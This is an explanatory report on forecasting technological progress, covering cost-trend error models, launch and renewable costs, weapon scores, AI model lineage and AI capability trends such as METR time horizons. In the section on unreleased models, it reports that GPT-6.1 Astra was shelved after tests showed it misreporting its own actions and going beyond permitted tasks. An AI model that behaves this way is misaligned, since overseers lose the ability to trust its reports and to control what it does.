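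A forecast is of little use without an estimate of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating Moore's law as a *random walk with drift*. If *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of cost in year *t*, then

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

where *μ* is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate. If a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, all later costs start from the higher level. In the more traditional approach, which fits a straight line to the logarithms, costs are expected to return to the line.

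The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes. Their average depends only on the first and last values:

estimated *μ* = [*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)]/*m*

The forecast for *τ* years ahead is the latest value plus *τ* times this estimate. It can go wrong in two ways.

- New shocks will occur. Each has variance *K*², so *τ* independent shocks have a total variance of *τK*².
- The estimated drift contains past shocks. An average of *m* shocks has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the estimate by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

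Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

This matches the formula in Farmer and Lafond, who also account for the forecaster having to estimate *K*. When they divide each error by the estimated *K*, the average squared error rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.12 for twenty.

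The uncertainty in a projection comes from future shocks and from not knowing the drift, the underlying average rate of improvement. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast horizon, *τ*, equals the number of years of past data, *m*. At shorter horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. At longer horizons, most comes from not knowing the drift. The main risk for a forecaster who uses ten years of data to look thirty years ahead is therefore that those ten years were unusual.

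Suppose a product costs $100 now and its cost has been falling by 10 per cent a year, with yearly noise of 15 per cent. In logarithms, the estimated drift is −0.10 and the noise, *K*, is 0.15. The table treats *K* as known.

| Yearly changes used | Years ahead | Central forecast | Standard deviation of error (log) | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $90 | 0.16 | $77–$107 |
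| 20 | 1 | $90 | 0.15 | $78–$106 |
| 5 | 10 | $37 | 0.82 | $16–$84 |
| 20 | 10 | $37 | 0.58 | $21–$66 |

Fifteen more years of data make almost no difference to next year's forecast but narrow the ten-year forecast considerably. The direction of change is also easier to predict over ten years than over one. With data on twenty yearly changes, the chance that the product will cost more than it does now is about 26 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after ten, because the expected fall in cost grows faster than the forecast error.

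### What happened in the hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Most were chemicals, and the rest included computer hardware, energy technologies, household appliances, foods and DNA sequencing. They made forecasts from every possible starting year, each time using only the five most recent yearly changes. This gave 8,212 forecasts, and they analysed the 6,391 that were for 20 years ahead or less.

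Five changes are very few, but short windows allow many tests. To pool the results, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise. Otherwise, the errors for a volatile technology such as the transistor, whose cost fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms, would have far outweighed those for milk, whose cost fell by 0.02. The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

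The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let 0.63 of each year's shock carry over into the next year. In the example with twenty yearly changes, this raises the standard deviation of the ten-year error from 0.58 to 0.78 and hardly changes that of the one-year error. With five changes, the ten-year standard deviation rises from 0.82 to 1.07.

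The carry-over of 0.63 was chosen because it matched the observed errors, so the match in overall size isn't independent evidence for the model. The individual records suggested a carry-over of only about 0.25, but those records are too short to estimate it well. Some of the extra error may instead come from rates of improvement that change over time. It is more impressive that one value worked for nearly all horizons from one to twenty years.

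Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they lengthened the window of past data to 16 years, the longest they report in detail, so the older data were still informative. At long horizons, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, but there was some evidence of it beyond that.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar modules, which had the same drift and noise as the product in the example, with 33 yearly changes available. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, and the formula with correlated shocks gives the same result. From a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, the central forecast for 2023 works out at $0.30. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026), a study of rocket costs that uses solar power for comparison, gives an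 actual price of $0.31 in 2023 dollars, or roughly $0.24 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about a quarter too high, a small error given that one standard deviation was a factor of two in either direction. However, this is only one technology, and the two studies may not have used the same price series.

### How separate steps add up to a trend

In a random walk, performance changes every year, but many products stay the same for a while and then improve suddenly. Sood and colleagues' Step And Wait model is meant to predict each of these steps. A forecaster interested in a longer period can instead add the steps together.

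Suppose steps arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, and each raises the logarithm of performance by an amount with mean *a* and standard deviation *s*. Over *τ* years, the expected number of steps is *λτ*, so the expected gain is *λτa*. Its variance has two sources. The sizes of the steps contribute *λτs*². Their number also varies, and for events that occur independently at a constant rate the variance of the number equals its mean, *λτ*. Each extra step adds about *a*, so this contributes *λτa*². Therefore

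variance of the gain = *λτ*(*a*² + *s*²)

With one step every three years on average, a mean gain of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the results are as follows.

| | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of steps | 1.7 | 10 |
| Expected gain (log) | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the gain | 90% | 37% |
| Chance of no step at all | 19% | under 0.01% |

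Over five years the forecast is nearly useless, since the standard deviation is almost as large as the gain. Over thirty years good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the trend is clear even though improvement is never smooth. The trend is still only a rough guide to the final level. A gain of 5.0 is about a 150-fold rise in performance, and the range within one standard deviation runs from 23-fold to 940-fold.

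Most of this uncertainty comes from the timing of the steps. If the steps arrived exactly every three years, the standard deviation over thirty years would fall from 1.8 to 0.95. A maker that releases improvements at regular intervals is therefore easier to forecast than one that waits for breakthroughs, even if the improvements vary just as much in size.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent. If one breakthrough makes the next more likely, or if a failure to improve drives away investors, good and bad periods will cluster and the true uncertainty will be larger. The calculation also assumes that the rate and average size of the steps are constant and that the forecaster knows them. The assumption that the forecaster knows them is easy to relax, because over long periods this process behaves like a random walk with a drift of 0.167 a year and a *K* of 0.34. If the forecaster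 estimates the drift from thirty years of data, the standard deviation of the thirty-year forecast rises from 1.8 to 2.6 under the earlier formula. With ten years of data, which would contain only three or four steps, it is 3.7. It is harder to check from past data whether the rate and average size of the steps are constant.

### Rockets and wind turbines

The cost of space launches shows how misleading it can be to assume a steady rate of improvement. Terzi and Nicoli compiled data on more than 4,400 launches and found that the average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 prices. But it fell to roughly $20,000 by the early 1970s and then stopped falling for about two decades. Someone in 1972 who extended the rate of the previous twelve years would have expected about $1,700 by 1992, less than half the actual cost in 2025.

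Terzi and Nicoli tested Wright's law on these data by fitting the curve to costs up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. Unlike Nagy and colleagues, they also had to forecast the amount launched. The best version assumed that cumulative payload would keep growing at its average rate from the previous thirty years. Its forecasts stayed within the model's margin of error until 2023. The method tended to underestimate the fall in cost, partly because annual payload grew by 31 per cent a year after 2020, compared with 4 per cent between 2000 and 2019. The test covers one technology and one starting date, so it adds only a little to the earlier tests.

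The data also show that a trend across an industry need not come from improvements within any one product line. Before 1995 costs rose within rocket families, and the average fell only because customers moved to cheaper families. Since then costs have also fallen within families, but the move to cheaper ones has lowered the average more. Over the whole period, a doubling of cumulative payload lowered the industry's average cost by about 21 per cent, while a doubling within one family lowered that family's cost by about 6 per cent. Anyone who studied only one rocket's launches would have greatly underestimated the industry's progress.

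An average rate of improvement can also hide differences between the parts of a technology's cost. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast the parts of solar and wind costs separately. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar installation have both fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, and forecast $43 for 2050.

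Suppose half of a $100 cost falls by 4 per cent a year and the other half never changes. The total falls by 2 per cent in the first year and can never go below $50. A projection that extends the 2 per cent rate stays close to the true total for the first few years, but after thirty years it gives $55, when the true total is $65.

Moore's law and Wright's law may also give different forecasts for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, if solar and wind continued to expand at their current rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036. Their expansion must slow before then. Under Moore's law the slowdown doesn't affect costs, and the forecast for solar power in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour. Under Wright's law costs fall more slowly once production growth slows, and the forecast is $12 to $15. The two laws gave similar forecasts in the past because production grew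 exponentially, which can't continue indefinitely.

### What the records leave out

Nearly all of these tests use unit cost, which researchers can compare across very different products but which doesn't capture new abilities. A forecaster could correctly predict the price of a transistor for decades without learning when computers would be able to recognise speech. Unit cost is also an imperfect measure of cost, because the unit changes. A television set made in 1970 was much better than one made in 1950. Farmer and Lafond reasonably argue that such flaws add noise, and that cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate.

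The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, so their sample, like any collection of long version histories, leaves out products that failed early. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how long a new technology's early rate of improvement will last.

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known this. Some of the 13 might have looked promising for five years and then disappointed, and a hindcast should count such errors. They found that removing half of the remaining technologies at random made little difference, but this can't show the effect of leaving out the original 13. Their error estimates are thus most trustworthy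 for technologies that we have other reasons to expect will keep improving.

### Eight centuries of infantry weapons

Some technologies have no obvious metric to extrapolate. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, tried to forecast the weapons foot soldiers will carry in 2050. Their data cover about 120 weapons introduced since 1200, from bows and crossbows to muskets and assault rifles. No single characteristic improved steadily, and projectile energy, for example, rose and fell.

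They therefore combined four characteristics into a score, which they call a *figure of regularity*:

score = (1.1 × 10⁻⁶) × *V*² × *D*^2.35 × *M*^0.61 × *R*^0.39

*V* is the projectile's speed in metres per second, *D* the effective range in metres, *M* the projectile's mass in kilograms and *R* the number of shots per minute. They did not derive the exponents from what wins battles. A computer chose them, together with the parameters of a growth curve, so that the scores would lie as close to the curve as possible. Of five types of curve, they preferred

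log₁₀(score) = 1.0 + (8.27 × 10⁻⁶) × (year − 1200)²

which rises faster than an exponential. The score is regular partly because they designed it to be, so a good fit to past weapons is weak evidence about future ones.

A better test is whether the early data predict later weapons. In *Discovering a Regularity*, an earlier version of the study, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) ran three hindcasts. They fitted the model to data up to 1800 to forecast the periods to 1900 and to 2015, then to data up to 1900 to forecast the period to 2015. The average error was 11 per cent for their preferred curve and 13 per cent for an ordinary exponential. These percentages almost certainly refer to the logarithm of the score. For a modern rifle, whose logarithm is about 6, an 11 per cent error would put the score off by a factor of between four and five. Kott and colleagues also used these results to help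 choose the curve, and they selected the four characteristics knowing how the history turned out, whereas a forecaster in 1800 might have picked others.

The curve gives a logarithm of 6.97 for 2050. The best existing weapon in the data has 6.18, so the logarithm would have to rise by about 0.80, which means a roughly sixfold increase in the score. To check whether this was feasible, Kott and colleagues looked at research under way and assumed that bullets would become 10 per cent faster and 80 per cent heavier, and that computerised aiming would extend the effective range by 70 per cent. These changes would add 0.08, 0.16 and 0.54 to the logarithm, for a total of 0.78.

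The close agreement between 0.78 and 0.80 is less convincing than it looks. The 2019 version gives 50 to 100 per cent as the plausible improvement in effective range, which puts the total anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. The curve is also too high for existing weapons. For 2018 it gives 6.53, more than twice the score of the best weapon in the data. Almost half of the predicted rise therefore comes from the existing gap between recent weapons and the curve.

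Even an accurate score would not identify the next family of weapons. Many combinations of speed, range, mass and rate of fire produce the same score. Bows and muskets also lie near the same curve, although gunsmiths did not develop muskets from bows. In 1800 the method might have predicted roughly how much infantry weapons would improve over the next century, but not that soldiers would carry repeating rifles by the end of it.

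## Are successive AI models built from one another?

An AI model's version number doesn't show whether it was built from the previous model, so GPT-5 is not necessarily a modified GPT-4. Programmers write only a small part of a language model. The rest consists of *weights*, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. A company can use the same code to train a model with entirely new weights, or it can train the existing weights a little more and release the result under a new name.

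### What one model can pass on to another

*Pretraining* starts with weights set to random numbers and adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, which produces a *base model*. *Further training*, or post-training, starts from existing weights and adjusts them for a purpose such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems. *Distillation* trains one model to imitate the outputs of another.

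Further training always counts as descent, because the new model starts with the old one's weights. Distillation counts in a weaker sense, since the new model gains abilities from the old one but reuses none of its parts. Pretraining from random weights is not descent in itself, but a team that does it usually reuses something else from an earlier model.

| What a new model can reuse | Does it count as descent? | Complication |
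|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Yes, as parts | Developers often don't name the source |
| Architecture (how the calculations are arranged) | Yes, as design | Rivals use similar published architectures |
| Training code | Yes, as code | Engineers rewrite much of it for larger models |
| Training data | Only if the developer selected or edited it | Unrelated models learn from the same public web pages |
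| Outputs of an earlier model | Yes, as know-how | The earlier model may belong to a competitor |
| Staff knowledge | Yes, as know-how | Staff move between companies |

Nearly every model descends from others by this broad standard, so the claim is about as hard to refute as Basalla's claim that every artefact has an antecedent. The claim that a model was built from an earlier model's weights is narrower and more informative.

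### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. According to DeepSeek's paper on the model, the engineers trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind the previous month's DeepSeek-V3, although the name suggests the start of a new series.

To build R1, DeepSeek's engineers first trained V3-Base on a few thousand worked solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The rewards were mostly for answers that a program could check. The engineers used this intermediate model to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. Finally, they trained the original V3-Base on all 800,000 examples and applied reinforcement learning again. R1's weights therefore come from V3-Base, and the intermediate model contributed only its outputs.

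A model built from an earlier model's weights can still improve greatly on it. DeepSeek made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to V3-Base, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent during that training.

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models. Their names all begin with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill", but their weights came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The order of release is also misleading, because DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier, unreleased model in the R1 series.

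### A higher number with less computing

People also tend to assume that a higher number means a larger model. For years this was a good rule for OpenAI's GPT series. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. To continue the pattern over the three steps from GPT-2, GPT-5 would have needed a million times as many arithmetic operations for pretraining, or about 10²⁷.

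GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, fitted the pattern fairly well. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump. The usual hundredfold step is two tenfold jumps, so half a version number corresponded to about half a step. He also said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the system it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster of computers was large enough, so the engineers had to spread the training across several.

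GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. It probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on further training a smaller model.

A rough rule shows how a company can do much more further training and still use less computing overall. Pretraining takes about

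*C* = 6*ND*

operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of *tokens*, or pieces of words, in the training text. Suppose one model has a trillion weights and learns from 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Another has 200 billion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵. Even if the company spends as much again on further training of the smaller model, the total is only 4.8 × 10²⁵.

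These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Outsiders estimate a model's size from indirect signs such as price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the GPT-4o price given on the *GPT 4.5* page. That suggests a much larger model, but a company can also set a high price to discourage use.

The amount of computing used to train GPT-5 doesn't show whether it was built from GPT-4.5. A smaller model can't simply contain a larger one's weights, but OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 on GPT-4.5's outputs. OpenAI could also have started from an older base model or pretrained a new one.

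### Meta's rebuilt system

Meta's Llama models were for years the best-known models whose weights anyone could download. In April 2026 the company followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as "the first product of a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Arab News' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that it had spent nine months rebuilding its "AI stack", the software and methods it uses to make models.

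According to Fortune (2026), Meta says it improved the architecture, the optimisation (how training adjusts the weights) and the selection of data. Based on its own comparison, Meta claims it can now match the abilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing.

Meta's AI staff changed as well. In 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he and Mark Zuckerberg had rebuilt the team "from the ground up". So some of the know-how behind Muse Spark probably came from outside Meta, as some of the know-how behind Windows NT came from DEC.

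Meta released Muse Spark through its existing products, including the Meta AI app, WhatsApp and Instagram, so users met it as the next version of an assistant they already had. It is less clear how much of Llama 4 Meta reused in building the model. A substantially new architecture usually requires new weights, so Muse Spark probably contains none of Llama 4's. But "improvements" to data selection could mean anything from a new collection of text to a better filter for the old one, and a team under pressure to release a model has little reason to discard working code.

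Later Muse models should share more with their predecessors than Muse Spark did. Meta describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company tests its methods on each generation before training a larger one. If Meta keeps to this plan, it will reuse code, design and methods from one generation to the next, even if it pretrains each larger model from random weights.

### Models that never became public versions

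In 2026 Google and OpenAI each gave up a planned release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would appear in June. On 30 September Google instead announced Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson said the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro (Reuters, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). At first only selected partners could use Argon, but two weeks later *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model was available to everyone.

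Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* infers from Google's releases that the company chose to concentrate on Gemini 4 instead of 3.5 Pro, though 3.5 Pro may also have disappointed in testing. Argon is larger than Google's earlier Pro models, so Google probably pretrained it separately. Google could still have reused 3.5 Pro's data and code, or trained Argon on 3.5 Pro's outputs. The company may have lost some staff knowledge during the delay, since Reuters reports that several leaders of the Gemini models left.

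OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testers saw more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

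OpenAI apparently cancelled only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls this a cancellation. *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that the model had done better than earlier ones on complex tasks and that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later GPT-6 models. The unreleased model may thus be an ancestor of several that customers will use.

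The version numbers show little of this. OpenAI used 6.1 for models outside the Astra line, including GPT-6.1 Terra, for which it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The Astra line therefore skips 6.1, although the GPT-6 series as a whole has no gap.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be the shelved model with more training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the two announcements nearly two months apart, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for part of that time. Pretraining a leading model usually takes months, so OpenAI had probably at least started training the base model for GPT-6.2 Astra by September. Given the reported plan, GPT-6.1's base is the most likely candidate, but GPT-6's base, or another already in training, would also fit the dates.

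### Family trees of open models

When developers publish a model's weights, other people can build on them, and many record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Each model's *metadata*, a short structured description, can name its parent model, licence, languages, task and other details.

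In these trees, developers make new models from old ones in four ways: they train a model further, compress it by storing its weights less precisely, attach a small set of additional weights, or merge several models into one. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 are compressed copies, and only two of the other five have offspring of their own. Some trees on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep.

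Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the words in the models' metadata, giving rare words more weight. They counted only further training as descent, so each model had a single parent. Valverde and Solé also kept one parent per programming language, but the simplification probably leaves out less for AI models, because merged models are rare. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. More surprisingly, two models trained from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

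Random changes could not easily produce this result. Suppose each offspring keeps a given metadata entry with probability *q*. It then matches its parent with probability *q*. Two offspring match if both keep the entry, or if both change it in the same way, so their chance of matching is at most

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This is greater than *q* only if *q* is below one half. If *q* is 0.8, for example, offspring match each other at most 68 per cent of the time and match their parent 80 per cent of the time. So at least some entries must change in the same direction in most offspring.

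The licence changed in 15 per cent of cases and the task in 23 per cent, too rarely on average to explain the pattern. It may arise partly because many developers use the same training software, which fills in some of the description automatically. Laufer and colleagues found signs of automatic text in about 30 per cent of the longer descriptions of derived models. These descriptions were about half as long as those of the parents.

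A developer can replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one without changing the model's weights. Laufer and colleagues found many licence changes of this kind, some of which may break the original terms. Their results are good evidence that people build new models from old ones on a huge scale, but weaker evidence about how similar the models are.

The trees also don't show whether the original developers build their own versions from one another, because Laufer and colleagues could use only recorded relationships. For example, they count two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated because Alibaba published each as a separate base model, though it surely used much of the same design and know-how for both.

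Other researchers have studied smaller families. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses models' ancestry to predict how well they will perform, and one of its experiments covers 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family. Of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, has the most recorded relatives. Even in this study, some models' ancestry records were incomplete.

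If the records are missing, researchers can try to infer a family tree from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests one method on five trees of seven or nine models each, all derived from small Llama and Qwen models. In four trees the models learned a mixture of tasks, such as mathematics, translation and summarising, while in the fifth they all learned to summarise. The method's answers can be checked because the true trees are known, but these trees are far smaller and tidier than the largest model families on Hugging Face.

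### What outsiders have to guess

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outside researchers can't compare one version's weights with another's. The companies also rarely disclose how many weights a model has, the full list of its training data, or whether a new version started from an older one's weights.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduces GPT-5.2 as the latest family in the GPT-5 series. It describes the training data as public internet text, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. That description would fit either a model trained further from GPT-5 or one pretrained from random weights.

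Several common claims about ancestry are therefore guesses. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm which base model GPT-5 started from, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the shelved GPT-6.1. Outsiders also cannot confirm that Muse Spark has none of Llama 4's weights or that Google used Gemini 3.5 Pro to make Argon. The Muse Spark claim has reasonable support because Meta says it changed the architecture, but the Argon claim has little support beyond companies' tendency to reuse their work.

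This secrecy makes it harder to predict when the next version will appear. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3 because it already had the base model. Pretraining a new one would have taken much longer. If a company builds some versions on old base models and others on new ones, the average interval between past versions may be a poor guide to the timing of the next release.

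## Have forecasts drawn from series of AI models held up?

To forecast the next AI model, an outsider needs a score and a date for each earlier one, but doesn't need to know which model it was built from. Scores are harder to get than dates because leading models soon answer nearly every question on a fixed test, or *benchmark*, correctly, and the test can't measure progress after that. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

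### How the two scales work

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50 per cent when *C* equals *D*. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If *α* is 4, a benchmark of difficulty 2 separates them clearly, with scores of 17 and 93 per cent. On one of difficulty 0.5 they would score 99 and nearly 100.

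A computer estimates all these values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can therefore be compared through other models tested on both. New results can also change an old model's estimated score. OpenAI's o1, for example, has 142.3 points in one edition of Epoch AI's table and 142.7 in a later one.

A single score for a model's overall ability does not show which kinds of task it is especially good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

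METR starts from the time a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out. A model's horizon depends on the kind of work. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

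Forecasters extend the ECI as a straight line, by so many points a year. They extend the horizon as an exponential with a constant doubling time. The two methods are roughly compatible, because Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to capability:

horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 about three hours. The relation accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

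### Two forecasts from the ECI

Epoch AI's table of record scores allows a simple hindcast. Each forecast below extends the straight line through two earlier models.

| Earlier models | Model to forecast | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8, March 2023) and GPT-4o (128.8, May 2024) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 132 | 150 |
| o1 (142.7, December 2024) and GPT-5 (150, August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 162 | 167 |

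GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by 3 points in 14 months. At that rate, the next 15 months should have brought a gain of about 3 more points, but the actual gain was 21. The later forecast was much better: the rate of improvement from o1 to GPT-5 implied a gain of 12 points over the next 13 months, and the actual gain was 17.

The first line missed reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. An early one, o1, scored nearly five years ahead of the line through GPT-4 and GPT-4o. AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate jump is ten years, and several models had raised the record between GPT-4o and o1. But a forecaster with a two-year horizon would still have found five years' progress in seven months abrupt.

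Re-estimation changes the forecasts only a little. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart in Ho and colleagues' paper and 24.2 points apart in Epoch AI's table, so one unit in the paper equals about 23 points in the table. Converting the paper's scores for GPT-4o and o1 at that rate moves the forecasts to 134 and 164, though 134 is still far too low.

Version numbers would have been a worse guide than dates. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later, while GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 and came out 13 months later. The gain per version fell by nearly a third, but the gain per year rose from 10 points to almost 16. Someone who expected GPT-6 to repeat the previous step would have forecast a score of 174 in January 2028, which is 7 points too high and 16 months too late.

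### A doubling time for every starting date

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 320 minutes. The last column shows that estimate projected a year ahead.

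| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Yearly growth, new tasks | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The new figure for the period since 2019 still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

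All three rates come from the same series, and the projections already differ fivefold after one year. Over longer periods, the projection depends almost entirely on the choice of window. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) carry a seven-month doubling forward and conclude that AI will be roughly 200 times more capable than GPT-5 by 2030. Over the same period, a doubling time of 131 days would give a multiple of about 5,500, and one of 89 days about 340,000. These multiples refer to task length, and nobody has shown that a model that completes tasks 200 times longer is 200 times more capable in any other sense.

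So far, trends fitted to shorter windows have given better forecasts. METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. The paper's headline doubling time of seven months implies 2.4-fold growth, so its suggestion of an acceleration was a better guide. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The three doubling times in the table imply horizons of 6.5, 7.5 and 9 hours for the new model, but METR measured about 12 hours.

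Neither result is a strong test. The nine months overlap with the data behind the faster rates, and the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts. Rates measured over short windows are also less certain because they are based on few models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the faster trend but expects a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning, and can't keep doing so once that share is large.

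*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides some independent support for a doubling time shorter than seven months. It found a doubling time of roughly five months on a different benchmark, with data from June 2023 to February 2026. However, it used language models to estimate how long the tasks take people, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

### What METR can no longer measure

The new tasks changed the trend partly by changing METR's estimates for models it had already measured. Its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. The time horizon grew 54-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 by the old estimates and 91-fold by the new ones.

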